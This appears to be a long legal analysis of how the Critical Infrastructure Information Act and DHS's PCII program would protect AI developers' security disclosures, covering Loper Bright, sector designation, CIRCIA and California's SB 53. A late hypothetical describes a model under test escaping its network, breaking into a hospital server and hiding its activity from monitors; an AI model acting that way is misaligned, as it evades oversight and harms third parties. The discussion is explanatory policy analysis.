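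A judge could rule between the two extremes by protecting the memorandum written for DHS, along with its drafts, but ordering the company to produce the audit it commissioned to run its business, perhaps under an order restricting who may read it. The rule's definition refers to analyses and conclusions "prepared and submitted as CII", which fits the memorandum much better than the audit. This result would be consistent with *Guillen* and seems the most likely. A company could benefit from it by writing a separate document for DHS and keeping it apart from its ordinary security files.

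### How much the rule counts after 2024

For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 decision. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it consistently. If Congress gave the agency power to settle a matter, judges must ensure that the agency stayed within that power.

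Congress told DHS to set "uniform procedures for the receipt, care, and storage" of submissions. Most of the PCII rule sets such procedures, and *Loper Bright* probably changes little for those parts. The definition of "used directly" is different because it governs what evidence judges may admit and what they may order a company to hand over. DHS also cited a general statute that lets department heads make rules about their own records, but a copy kept by a company is not a department record.

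DHS would therefore have to persuade the judge. It can point out that it adopted the definition in 2006 after public comment, gave a reason for it and has kept it since. But CISA now tells companies on its website that the program doesn't protect the copy they keep, which a judge may see as inconsistent, and DHS has no particular expertise in civil procedure.

*Loper Bright* (2024) may have hurt companies less than it first appears. In *Adams Fruit Co. v. Barrett* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department on when injured farmworkers could sue, because Congress had left those suits to the courts. Even while *Chevron* was in force, a judge could have refused to defer to DHS on discovery for the same reason. *Loper Bright* left in place earlier decisions upholding agency rules under *Chevron*, but neither Brick Township nor Santa Clara gives the PCII rule that kind of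 support.

Other generous parts of the rule are also vulnerable to challenge. For example, the rule treats validation as settling whether a company acted in good faith, but a judge may prefer to examine the company's motives. The FOIA exemption is much safer because it is in the Act itself. Judges in FOIA cases already decided such questions afresh, though, and could disagree with the Program Office about whether a document was critical infrastructure information.

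### What happened to the critics' predictions

Steinzor and others warned in 2002 that companies would use the Act to hide dangers and misconduct. The Brick Township case shows part of what they feared. The Center for Effective Government's *First Public Case of Critical Infrastructure Information* (2005) called it the first public example of the Act being used to hide information, and doubted that the Act should protect information requested before it was submitted. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told the Reporters Committee that the utility seemed to be using the Act "as a tactic to evade open government laws". Santa Clara County also turned to DHS only after someone had asked for its data.

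In both cases the Program Office validated a large database that contained plenty of ordinary property information. This bears out Steinzor's complaint that the label would be too easy to get, despite the review that DHS had added. McAdams offered the critics some reassurance in a footnote, quoting the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's view that "firms cannot use DHS as a 'black hole'" for information that would otherwise have become public. But the remark wasn't needed to decide the case, and it helps only if courts are willing to order disclosure of the original.

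Neither database was evidence of a leaking tank or a concealed crime. The public bodies seem to have wanted control over their maps, and in Santa Clara's case the income from selling them. These disputes came to light only because the requesters already knew the maps existed. Someone living near a dangerous plant may not know that its owner has written a report on the danger, and if the owner sends that report to DHS, the Act hides both the report and the owner's name. Successful concealment would leave almost no public trace, so the lack of known scandals is weak evidence that companies have behaved well.

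Prosecutors can use PCII, and former employees and plaintiffs can expose a danger using other sources. They might then discover that the company had also reported the danger to DHS. GAO and the DHS inspector general could investigate more directly, since the rule lets both of them see PCII. They could sample submissions and check how many described a hazard that the company was legally required to report elsewhere, and whether it had done so.

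## Whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure

The CII Act protects information about the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems. A power company that sends an audit to the PCII Program Office can assume that it owns critical infrastructure, but an AI developer can't, because neither Congress nor, it appears, any court has said whether an AI model is critical infrastructure or a protected system. The developer has to argue from the definitions of those terms.

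The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a law that Congress passed in October 2001. An asset qualifies only if it is "so vital to the United States" that its incapacity or destruction would be debilitating. The Congressional Research Service calls this wording "asset-centric and consequence oriented". An official who applies it estimates how badly the country would suffer without the asset. The definition doesn't mention industries or sectors.

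Officials can set the threshold for critical infrastructure high or low. DHS keeps a classified list of assets whose loss could be catastrophic for a region or the whole country. It has judged them by likely deaths, economic losses, length of evacuations and harm to national security. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, and DHS considered only 88 of them especially critical. The PCII program appears to be less selective. Nothing in the Act limits protection to assets on the list, and by 2006 the Program Office had validated submissions from food and chemical companies.

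### What a sector designation does

Presidents have divided critical infrastructure into sectors by directive, and there are now 16, including energy, dams and financial services. In each sector, a sector risk management agency leads the federal government's work with companies. CISA coordinates the whole system and leads eight sectors itself, including information technology and communications.

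Designation mainly affects who gets the government's attention and help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists some of the services it can bring, often for free, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the company. A developer worried about foreign spies would especially value that intelligence. Designation can also bring reporting duties, because the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA applies to companies in the designated sectors.

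A company doesn't meet the CII Act's definition of critical infrastructure just by belonging to a designated sector. A two-person firm that repairs office laptops works in information technology, but its closure wouldn't seriously harm the country. An asset vital enough to meet the definition would qualify even if no sector included it. If the president designated the AI industry as critical, that would still help a developer in practice, because an official in the Program Office would hesitate to reject its audit.

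### The developer's own data centers and models

It is easier to argue that data centers are critical infrastructure than that AI developers are. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how an attack on a single specialized substation or large transformer could take an AI data center offline for months. Most AI data centers have only short-term backup power. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

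CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, seems to accept this part of the argument. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and he gave data centers and communications infrastructure as examples. He described AI itself as something critical infrastructure supports and produces. He was speaking at an airport security conference and was not interpreting the CII Act, but his agency includes the Program Office. A developer would be wise to describe its audit as one of computing facilities, if that is accurate.

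Whether a data center counts as critical infrastructure depends largely on what it does. If a center that only trains future models shut down for a month, the developer would lose time and money, but the public might not notice. A center that runs a model for hospitals and government offices has a much better claim.

The models are harder to classify. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. They also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when a model fails. If they are right, a model the country could do without today might meet the definition in a few years.

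ARI's evidence about the present mostly shows that people use AI, not that they depend on it. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and the Department of Transportation uses it to predict flight delays. Without these tools, reviews would slow down and passengers would get worse predictions, but flights would continue. ARI's military examples are stronger. The Pentagon has made Palantir's Maven Smart System an official long-term program, and US forces have used AI tools for targeting in Iran. Losing a model during a war could directly harm national security.

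If one developer's service fails, many customers can switch to a rival's, which weakens the claim that any single model is vital. Switching is slower for a customer that has built and tested its own software around one model, and impossible if both models run in the same damaged data center. ARI adds that a handful of companies supply the models on which many other products run, so a flaw in one model could spread widely. Only a developer with a large share of some essential use could make this argument about itself.

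Losing one copy of a model's weights would change little for the country, because the developer normally keeps several. But customers would miss the running service, which combines the weights with hardware and other software. The audit in the opening example concerned the servers that hold the model and the computing cluster around them. The audit would fit the definition best if those servers also supported the service that customers rely on.

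### Joining an existing sector

An AI developer might not need a new sector, because it could claim a place in information technology or communications. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the think tank FDD, listed data centers among the "evolving components" of those two sectors in April testimony to a House subcommittee. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) instead criticizes the lack of a separate designation for the data center industry, which it says leaves no federal agency responsible for leading the response to an attack on the industry. It calls for a streamlined federal framework to make data centers easier to build and to update their security.

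Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who worked on infrastructure risk, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to eventually cover at least the frontier models, through either a new sector or an existing one. He also said that CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, the council system the agency introduced in July. CISA could therefore add OpenAI or Anthropic without waiting for a presidential memorandum. According to CyberScoop, only one of the four types of council is for the designated sectors. Others deal with particular industries or with threats that cross sectors, so a developer could probably join one of those even without a sector.

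This would be the quickest way for a developer to gain official recognition. The director's decision would show that CISA wants to work with the company, but a judge in a FOIA case or a civil suit would still have to decide whether the audited system was critical infrastructure or a protected system.

### Banks, hospitals and utilities that depend on a model

Third, the developer's system may qualify as a protected system if it "directly or indirectly" affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility that belongs to someone else. The U.S. Code's definition includes "processing instructions" and stored data, so the term easily covers model weights and the servers that hold them, but it is difficult to show that they affect a facility's viability.

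"Viability" suggests that the facility's ability to keep operating must be at stake. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can go back to having staff write them. A bank may find it harder to do without a fraud-detection model, but Pendleton and colleagues observe that when such a model fails, someone might only get an unnecessary fraud alert. They contrast this with an AI-enabled control system at an electric or water utility, whose failure could cut off power or water. The developer of a model inside that control system has a strong claim, especially if the utility no longer employs enough people to run the plant manually.

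The word "indirectly" makes the claim easier to support. The model might help a utility's security staff find intruders, or help a software supplier write the code that the utility runs, without controlling any equipment itself. At some point the connection becomes too remote to count. Almost every large computer system now has some effect on a power plant or a hospital, and Congress presumably didn't mean to protect information about all of those systems.

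A developer can prepare for this argument by finding out which of its customers run critical facilities, what tasks they give the model, and how long they could manage without it. A utility's written statement that it has no workable manual backup would be better evidence than the developer's total number of users. But many customers use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know that a utility depends on its model.

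This is probably the best legal argument for most developers, because it doesn't require them to show that AI as a whole is infrastructure. It is consistent with Andersen's view that AI is a capability rather than infrastructure, since a protected system needn't itself be critical infrastructure. However, the argument covers only systems with the necessary connection. An audit of a separate research cluster would not qualify just because the company sells a different model to a water utility.

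### Stolen weights keep working

An AI developer's greatest fear is theft of its model weights, which fits the definition of critical infrastructure badly because the definition concerns incapacity or destruction. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the developer still has them, its models run as usual, and customers notice nothing. The theft may be a disaster, but it has not incapacitated or destroyed anything. The danger of theft therefore does not by itself show that the weights are critical infrastructure.

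Under the definition, harm to national security counts only if it results from the loss of the asset. The theft of a model could harm national security in other ways. The thief might use a model that is good at hacking to attack hospitals or the power grid, and a hostile government would gain for almost nothing a technology that took billions of dollars to develop. Both dangers are serious, but they come from someone else having the model. The recipe for a nerve agent would also threaten national security in the wrong hands, but that does not make the recipe infrastructure.

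The reply is more convincing for assets that stop doing their job once someone copies them. An encryption key is a clear example because it no longer keeps messages secret after an enemy copies it, even though the owner's file is intact. One could reasonably say that the theft has incapacitated the key. A developer could make a similar argument about a model that it offers only to trusted defenders so that they can find software flaws before attackers do. If attackers steal the model, the defenders lose their head start, but they can still use it to find flaws, so the model has lost only part of its value. A court would probably not stretch "incapacity" far enough to cover most stolen models.

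The problem is much smaller if the developer can show that its system is critical for some other reason. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure information covers both the "compromise" and the incapacitation of a system, along with the system's ability to resist either. For instance, a bank's payment system is critical because payments would stop without it. A report on how hackers could copy customer records from that system is also covered, even though copying them would not stop payments. Similarly, if an AI system qualifies because others depend on it, information about the theft of its weights is covered too.

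| System | Does the country or a critical facility depend on it? | Would the Act cover information about theft of its weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that helps to control a regional power grid | Yes | Yes |
| A model that many banks use to detect fraud | Possibly | Only if the banks' dependence is serious enough |
| A model that people use mainly to write email | Probably not | Probably not |
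| An unreleased model with exceptional hacking abilities | Not yet | Probably not, unless it shares systems with a model that qualifies |

An unreleased model may be the one that thieves want most, but it has the weakest claim to be critical infrastructure because nobody relies on it yet. The claim is stronger if the developer guards all its models with the same accounts and servers, since a flaw that exposes the new model would then expose the older ones as well. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter or delete them, which would disrupt the service. If Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, as the security blogger wrote, the restricted model's weights are also those of a product on general sale.

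The definition of a protected system may also help cover the theft of a model, because it doesn't contain the words "incapacity or destruction". A thief with a private copy of a model could test attacks on it until one worked, then use that attack on the version inside a utility's control system, so the theft would threaten the utility. A broader argument is that a stolen hacking model "indirectly" affects every facility it could help someone attack. A judge would probably reject that reading, because it would make almost any weapon a protected system.

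### The proposal for an AI sector

ARI's August report asks the president to avoid these uncertainties by designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its proposed sector has four parts:

- the models and related software, including weights and the systems that developers use to evaluate and align models;
- data centers and the hardware that runs AI;
- the design and manufacture of specialized chips;
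- the platforms that deliver AI to users.

This covers far more than the few frontier developers, although ARI also wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to classify systems by risk to help decide which companies to include.

Kelly and Maksimov apply a framework that CISA proposed in 2021. Its criteria are that a sector provides common functions, that its disruption would be debilitating, that existing rules are inadequate to manage its risks, and that its companies would benefit from the coordination that designation brings. To support its claim that existing rules are inadequate, ARI cites the theft of model weights, a risk it says has no parallel in other sectors. To argue that disruption would be debilitating, it relies mainly on other evidence, such as the vulnerability of power supplies and fiber links and the number of services built on a few models. It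 concludes that a single attack could spread across several sectors. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice wrote for the group that companies' voluntary measures should not be AI's only protection.

Proposals for other new sectors have failed before. CISA suggested considering space systems and the bioeconomy, but President Biden left both out when he renewed the sector framework in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough". ARI answers that space already had regulators, including the Federal Communications Commission, whereas no comparable authority oversees AI. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the officials' point about space. ARI's main argument for an AI sector is that all the others use AI, which is very close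 to the officials' reason for not creating a space sector.

The proposal would appeal to developers because intelligence agencies would assess threats to the AI sector and share what they legally could with the industry, which is the help the company in the opening example wanted. But ARI also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit the security of AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. A company that values the PCII program for keeping its audits from regulators may not think the help is worth the added oversight.

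### The contest over who would lead

ARI's report recommends having a lead agency but doesn't name one. CyberScoop described the report as recommending CISA, and Maksimov argued for CISA in an interview. She said AI will affect finance, energy and government, so the lead should be an agency that already coordinates across them. CISA also has experience running eight sectors and handling security problems that cross industries.

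Making CISA the primary agency for AI would suit a company that wants to use the PCII program, because the agency that receives its submissions would also know its industry. But Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over the role. In his experience with space, everyone in government had to agree on the primary agency, which made the documents "very difficult" to finish. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have become more prominent in AI policy under President Trump, and either might object to choosing CISA.

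Others doubt that CISA has the capacity. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that former officials and industry leaders feared the agency could no longer prepare utilities and banks for a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Robert Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote the Carnegie study, thinks the agency is well placed to lead and that the government will eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But he warned that the 16 existing sectors "are all over the place" in how well they function, so adding another sector on the same model might achieve little.

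Andersen seems less interested in formal designations than ARI is. In March he said that relationships with companies should guide which agency takes the lead, according to CyberScoop. By the summer he was describing a move from broad sectors toward the specific systems adversaries are most likely to attack.

### The administration's position since September

The White House has since chosen to cooperate with AI companies without making them a critical infrastructure sector. On September 29 it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described AI as a tool for protecting critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026,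 *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents in their systems.

On October 4, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed "critical infrastructure providers and AI companies" among the groups it would consult, as if the two were separate. A list in a news report has no legal force, but this one matches how Andersen and Cairncross talk about AI. A month later, CISA had no visible part in the task force. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported experts' concern that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

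CISA has begun choosing companies for security talks by a method that is closer to the statutory test than the sector system is. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported in November that the agency had picked about 100. A government working group first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defense. CISA then chose the ones that also appeared in five to six years of intelligence about what adversaries seemed to value.

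A frontier AI developer would probably rank high on adversary interest, but whether its function is vital enough is the same question as under the CII Act. Andersen did not name the companies. He said CISA would also need to talk to the firms those companies depend on, such as a port's energy and telecommunications providers, so it might talk to an AI developer as a supplier even if the developer was not on the original list.

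As of early December 2026, there are still 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the president does not appear to have added AI or data centers. The Program Office does not appear to have published a position on AI developers either. A developer can still submit an audit to find out whether it qualifies, with little risk, because it can withdraw the submission before a refusal becomes final. It has a good argument that the audit qualifies if its model helps run a power grid or a water system, but the office will probably refuse if the developer can show only that a thief would want the model's weights.

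## Which AI security disclosures the program would protect

Suppose the developer's main model helps run several electric utilities that have no workable manual backup, and the Program Office accepts the developer's argument that the servers behind the model are a protected system. For the Act to protect what the developer tells the government, the information must still concern the security of those servers or of another critical system, the developer must volunteer it, and the right office must receive it. Some of what AI companies now report fails at least one of these conditions.

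### The audit, from a records request to a criminal inquiry

The audit in the opening example clearly qualifies for protection. The definition of critical infrastructure information (CII) explicitly includes security testing and risk audits, and DHS did not demand the document. The company uploads it to the Program Office with the express statement, and the office validates it.

Some months later, a reporter files a FOIA request with CISA for any audits of the company's model security. CISA must withhold the audit under Exemption 3. It probably can't even confirm that it has one, because the request names the company and the Act also protects the submitter's identity.

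If the reporter sues and the judge decides that the servers are not critical, the company can still rely on other FOIA exemptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, neither the PCII procedures nor a failure to follow them removes those exemptions. Exemption 4 would probably keep the audit from the reporter, and the company could cite the program itself as the government's assurance of privacy. The company would, however, lose the program's limits on lawsuits and regulators.

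Now suppose the company sells shares to the public, and its prospectus assures investors that the company tightly controls access to its weights. A thief then copies the weights through the forgotten account. The share price falls and shareholders sue, claiming that the prospectus misled them. They want to prove that the company knew about the account, but without the company's consent they can't use CISA's copy of the audit as evidence or in discovery. They may be able to get the company's own copy, but no court has settled that question.

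The shareholders also have to set out what the company knew before they can demand any documents, because a 1995 law normally freezes discovery in federal securities suits until the judge has decided whether the complaint is detailed enough to go ahead. Former employees often supply these details, and the Act does not stop them from talking. If the case survives, the shareholders can question executives under oath about the account, whether or not the audit is protected.

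Prosecutors can get the audit much more easily. If they suspect that executives knew the prospectus was false, CISA can give them the audit, because the Act lets officials use a submission to further the investigation or prosecution of any criminal act. Under the rule, a federal law enforcement official must coordinate the disclosure, and the official who makes it must notify the program manager in writing, but nobody has to notify the company. A grand jury could also subpoena the original.

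A criminal trial might help the shareholders too. If prosecutors show the audit in open court, the shareholders could cite section 673(c) of the U.S. Code, which preserves the use of information "lawfully and properly disclosed generally or broadly to the public". The company would answer that the exhibit is still its submission, which nobody may use directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. No court appears to have decided the question.

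### What changes when the developer sells shares

In securities suits, the limit on direct use doesn't apply to the two kinds of material that the Act's definition of "voluntary" excludes.

One exclusion covers anything that accompanied an offer or sale of securities "when made", according to the definition on FindLaw, a legal reference site. This includes the prospectus, which is public and so could not be CII anyway. The exclusion has more effect on material that only some investors see, such as slides about the company's defenses that its bankers show to pension funds. If the company also sends those slides to CISA, it can't claim protection for them when shareholders sue.

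The words "when made" should keep the audit protected. The company wrote it to find weaknesses and sent it to CISA for help with them, so it did not accompany an offer at the time. If the company later shows a copy to large investors, the shareholders can probably use that copy, but CISA's copy should stay protected. A developer that plans to sell shares would still be wise to send its audit to CISA well before the sale and keep it out of the sales material.

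The other exclusion covers documents filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with banking regulators "pursuant to section 78l(i)", which deals with securities issued by banks. DHS's rule applies that phrase to both kinds of filing, and on that reading the exclusion barely affects an AI company. A judge could instead decide that the phrase applies only to filings with banking regulators, in which case everything a company files with the SEC would be excluded. The difference would matter only for filings that the SEC keeps confidential, since public ones are not CII.

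If a customer sued over the same theft, neither exclusion would apply. The company could still claim protection for the slides it gave CISA if they were not customarily public.

Public companies must generally disclose a cyber incident to investors in an SEC filing within four business days of deciding that it is material. Under section 673(d), sending the details to CISA doesn't satisfy that duty either.

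### An intrusion reported to the FBI or the NSA first

During an intrusion, a company will call whoever seems most likely to help. Suppose its engineers notice a large flow of data to an unfamiliar server and suspect a foreign intelligence service. They send their logs to the FBI and a contact at the National Security Agency (NSA).

The logs are CII because they describe an actual compromise of a protected system, and the company has volunteered them. But the Act protects only what a company submits to DHS, and neither the FBI nor the NSA is part of DHS. The two agencies may still be able to withhold the logs from the public, since FOIA exempts classified information and law enforcement records whose release could interfere with an investigation. These exemptions don't stop either agency from showing the logs to a regulator, and they don't limit what a plaintiff can do with a copy.

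The company can close part of the gap by sending the same logs to the Program Office with an express statement. The Act then protects CISA's copy from the moment the office receives it. The logs remain eligible even though the FBI saw them first, because they are still not customarily public. The FBI's copy stays unprotected because the FBI obtained it in a way the Act does not cover.

It would be simpler to send the logs only to CISA and ask it to share them. The Program Office can give PCII to employees of other federal agencies for security purposes, and their copies keep the marking and the restrictions. The logs would therefore be protected at every step, which they would not be if the company sent them to the FBI first. This route is slower, especially if the other agency has no PCII program, as the NSA had none in 2006. A company that is losing its weights should not wait for CISA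 to share the logs. It can tell the FBI by telephone what investigators need to start work, then call the Program Office and send its detailed written analysis there.

The same gap exists outside emergencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. A developer might describe its defenses to CAISI's staff while arranging a test. Commerce may promise confidentiality, but the Act will apply only if the recipient is a designee. The program manager could appoint a designee at CAISI. Even then, the developer would need to submit the description with an express statement, so an engineer's casual remark to a tester would not qualify.

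Even within DHS, protection may depend on who receives the information. The Act protects submissions to the department, but under the rule, information that does not go to the Program Office or a designee "will not qualify for protection". A company that emailed properly marked logs to some other CISA analyst would have a decent argument that the Act overrides the rule, but it could avoid the dispute by sending them to the Program Office or a designee.

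### When CISA requires the report

A submission is voluntary unless DHS compels it. A company can therefore voluntarily send CISA a copy of a report that California or the Department of Commerce requires, but a report that CISA requires isn't voluntary.

CISA can't yet require AI developers to report security incidents. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Other organizations could report voluntarily and have the information protected under the PCII program. Once CISA issues its final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

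CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed a statutory deadline of October 2025 to finish it. According to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, the agency then missed a May 2026 target, and the government set a new one for September. The rule went to the White House on October 1 and was still under review on November 10. Its text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October post by the law firm Wiley, said it was unclear how far CISA had changed its proposal, which had drawn many comments about who would have to report.

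The proposal would cover any organization in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, or about 316,000 organizations by one industry estimate. A leading AI developer would almost certainly be large enough. If it tells the Program Office that it belongs to the information technology sector, it will find it hard to deny this to CISA's enforcement staff. The theft of model weights would probably be serious enough to report, because CIRCIA covers a substantial loss of confidentiality as well as disruption.

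A report that CIRCIA requires can't be PCII, because part of DHS compels it. The company still gets CIRCIA's own protections, some of which are stronger than PCII's, under *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* in the U.S. Code. Like PCII, a required report is exempt from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws. Nobody may use it as evidence, demand it in discovery or "otherwise" use it in a court or regulatory proceeding, whereas the CII Act bars only direct use in civil suits.

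CIRCIA also sets stricter limits on the use of disclosures in criminal inquiries. Officials may use a report to prosecute only an offense that arises out of the reported incident, or one on a list that includes computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. Lying to investors does not clearly fall into either category, so an executive investigated for it would be safer if the company had described the flaw in a required report than in an audit it submitted voluntarily.

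The PCII program gives more protection than CIRCIA in two respects. DHS's 2016 guidance forbids officials to use PCII to develop new cybersecurity regulations, while CIRCIA lets them use reports for that purpose. DHS also claims in its PCII rule to protect a company's own copies of what it submits, while CIRCIA leaves the company's ordinary logs and audits open to discovery.

After an intrusion, a covered developer could therefore send CISA both the report that CIRCIA requires and the older audit, which it would volunteer as PCII. It should send them separately so that nobody can later claim the audit was part of the required report.

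A developer that fails to report could lose both kinds of protection. CISA may first ask it for information, and CIRCIA protects the answer. If the developer doesn't answer, CISA can issue a subpoena. Frank Balonis, a security executive at the software company Kiteworks, told Poireault that CIRCIA's protection "doesn't cover the underlying incident or a response compelled by subpoena". The CII Act wouldn't protect a subpoenaed response either, because the response would not be voluntary.

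CIRCIA will also change what happens to the logs that the company sent to the FBI. Once the final rule takes effect, the U.S. Code's *Federal sharing of incident reports* will require any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. The logs should then reach CISA, but they probably won't become PCII, because the FBI's report may not carry an express statement and nothing requires the FBI to send it through the Program Office. CIRCIA's own protections are also for reports that the company itself submits to CISA. CISA must respect any stricter confidentiality duties that the FBI had, but a company that wants the Act's protection still has to make its own submission.

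### Flaws that a model finds in other companies' software

An AI developer might use its model to search widely used software for security flaws. Suppose the model finds one in a program that controls valves at water plants, and the developer reports it to CISA.

Here the developer doesn't have to show that its own systems are critical, because the definition of CII doesn't require the submitter to own the system, and CISA accepts submissions from outside analysts. A flaw in a photo-editing program would not qualify, but software that controls water plants is a strong case, so this report may have a better claim to protection than the audit of the developer's own servers.

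CISA's copy of the information should qualify as PCII even if the vendor objects that security researchers customarily publish such flaws once a fix is ready. The Program Office considers whether the information was customarily public when the company submitted it, and few people who find a dangerous flaw publish it before anyone can fix it. CISA's copy will remain PCII even after the vendor announces the flaw.

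The program is less useful for reporting software flaws than its broad coverage suggests, because a vendor needs the details of a flaw to fix it. CISA can warn "relevant companies" while concealing the source, but the rule's provisions for sharing the full document cover only governments and their contractors. The developer can send the vendor a separate copy or consent to disclosure. PCII protection would then mainly prevent others from using FOIA to collect the developer's reports of unfixed flaws, which has some value if the developer has sent CISA hundreds of them.

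The Act also gives the developer some control over other people's lawsuits. If the flaw causes a spill and the water plant sues the vendor, the plant can't directly use the developer's submission without the developer's written consent. The vendor can neither release the submission to defend itself nor keep it secret if the developer consents. But the plant can demand the copy that the developer sent to the vendor. The vendor did not submit that copy to anyone, so even DHS's broad definition of direct use probably doesn't cover it.

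A developer should also ask how its model found the flaw. If the model broke into a working water plant, rather than testing a copy of the software on the developer's own machines, the report may describe a crime, and CISA could send it to prosecutors.

### The cryptographic weaknesses reported in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before describing them publicly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the NSA had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after disclosures from the two companies. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

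A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is harder to classify than a flaw in a valve program, because it belongs to the algorithm rather than to a particular computer, and because cryptographers customarily publish their results. But a protected system can be a process or a set of processing instructions, and banks and utilities use cryptography to keep intruders out. A report that explained which critical systems depended on the algorithm, and how an attacker could break into them, would fit the definition well. A proof alone would be less likely to qualify, though it might do so as material needed to explain such a report.

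The companies seem to have volunteered the findings. A request from the NSA would not change that, because only compulsion by DHS would make the submission involuntary. The main uncertainty is which office the companies told first, which does not appear to be public. If they told only the NSA or the White House, the Act doesn't apply, even if the NSA then briefed CISA, because that briefing would have come from an agency rather than from the companies.

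The Act may not have been necessary, because nobody is likely to sue Anthropic over a weakness in an algorithm it didn't design, and the finding doesn't reveal a violation for a regulator to punish. The main danger is a leak. The government can classify its own copy, which would then have tighter storage rules and heavier criminal penalties than under the PCII program. Classification would also rule out the program's online form, where submitters must confirm that none of their files is classified. A company with a finding of this kind would sensibly take it to the NSA instead of the Program Office, and would lose little by doing so.

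### A model that leaves its test environment

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups cited recent incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes". They complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents involving unreleased models.

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack. The model finds a gap in the network around the test, reaches the internet and breaks into a hospital's server. The developer writes a report on the gap, the break-in, the model's efforts to hide what it was doing, and the training that may have encouraged them.

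The account of the break-in is probably critical infrastructure information (CII). The definition covers attacks on critical systems, including "unauthorized access", and doesn't require a human attacker. Whether software can violate the law by itself is debatable, but the definition also covers attacks that threaten public health, as an intrusion at a hospital easily could. The network gap is also CII if the same network protects the model that the utilities use.

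The training and the model's attempts at concealment concern the model's safety, and a finding that a model tends to deceive its developer is not in itself information about infrastructure. But the rule also protects material that is reasonably necessary to explain critical infrastructure information or put it in context. A page on why the model looked for a way out would probably qualify, but a hundred pages of unrelated test results would not.

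The Program Office marks whole documents, however, so a developer could put embarrassing safety findings into a security report in the hope that the office would protect them too. Steinzor's example of the leaking tank raises the same concern. The Act would keep the government's copy from the public and limit its use by regulators, but it would not stop a congressional committee from receiving the report. Nor would it stop an employee of the developer from describing the incident from memory, since the Act's penalty applies only to federal officials. The hospital could also report what it found on its own server. A developer acting in good faith would write separate security and safety reports, which would also make the security report easier to validate.

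### What California requires

The developer may also have to report to California. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

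The law covers fewer security incidents than its name suggests. Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The company in the opening example most fears that a spy agency will quietly copy its weights, but it would not have to report this on the ground of theft alone. Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. If nobody at the hospital is hurt, the developer would have to report the escape only if it met another part of the definition.

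The most likely category is the one on deception. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The developer designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so it would struggle to use that exception if the model hid its activity from the company's monitors.

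The developer can send CISA a copy of its California report. DHS did not compel the developer to send it, so the copy is voluntary under the CII Act, and CISA can protect the part that is CII. The Act does not protect California's copy because the state did not get it from DHS. But the state law exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act, according to the text published by CounselStack, a legal database.

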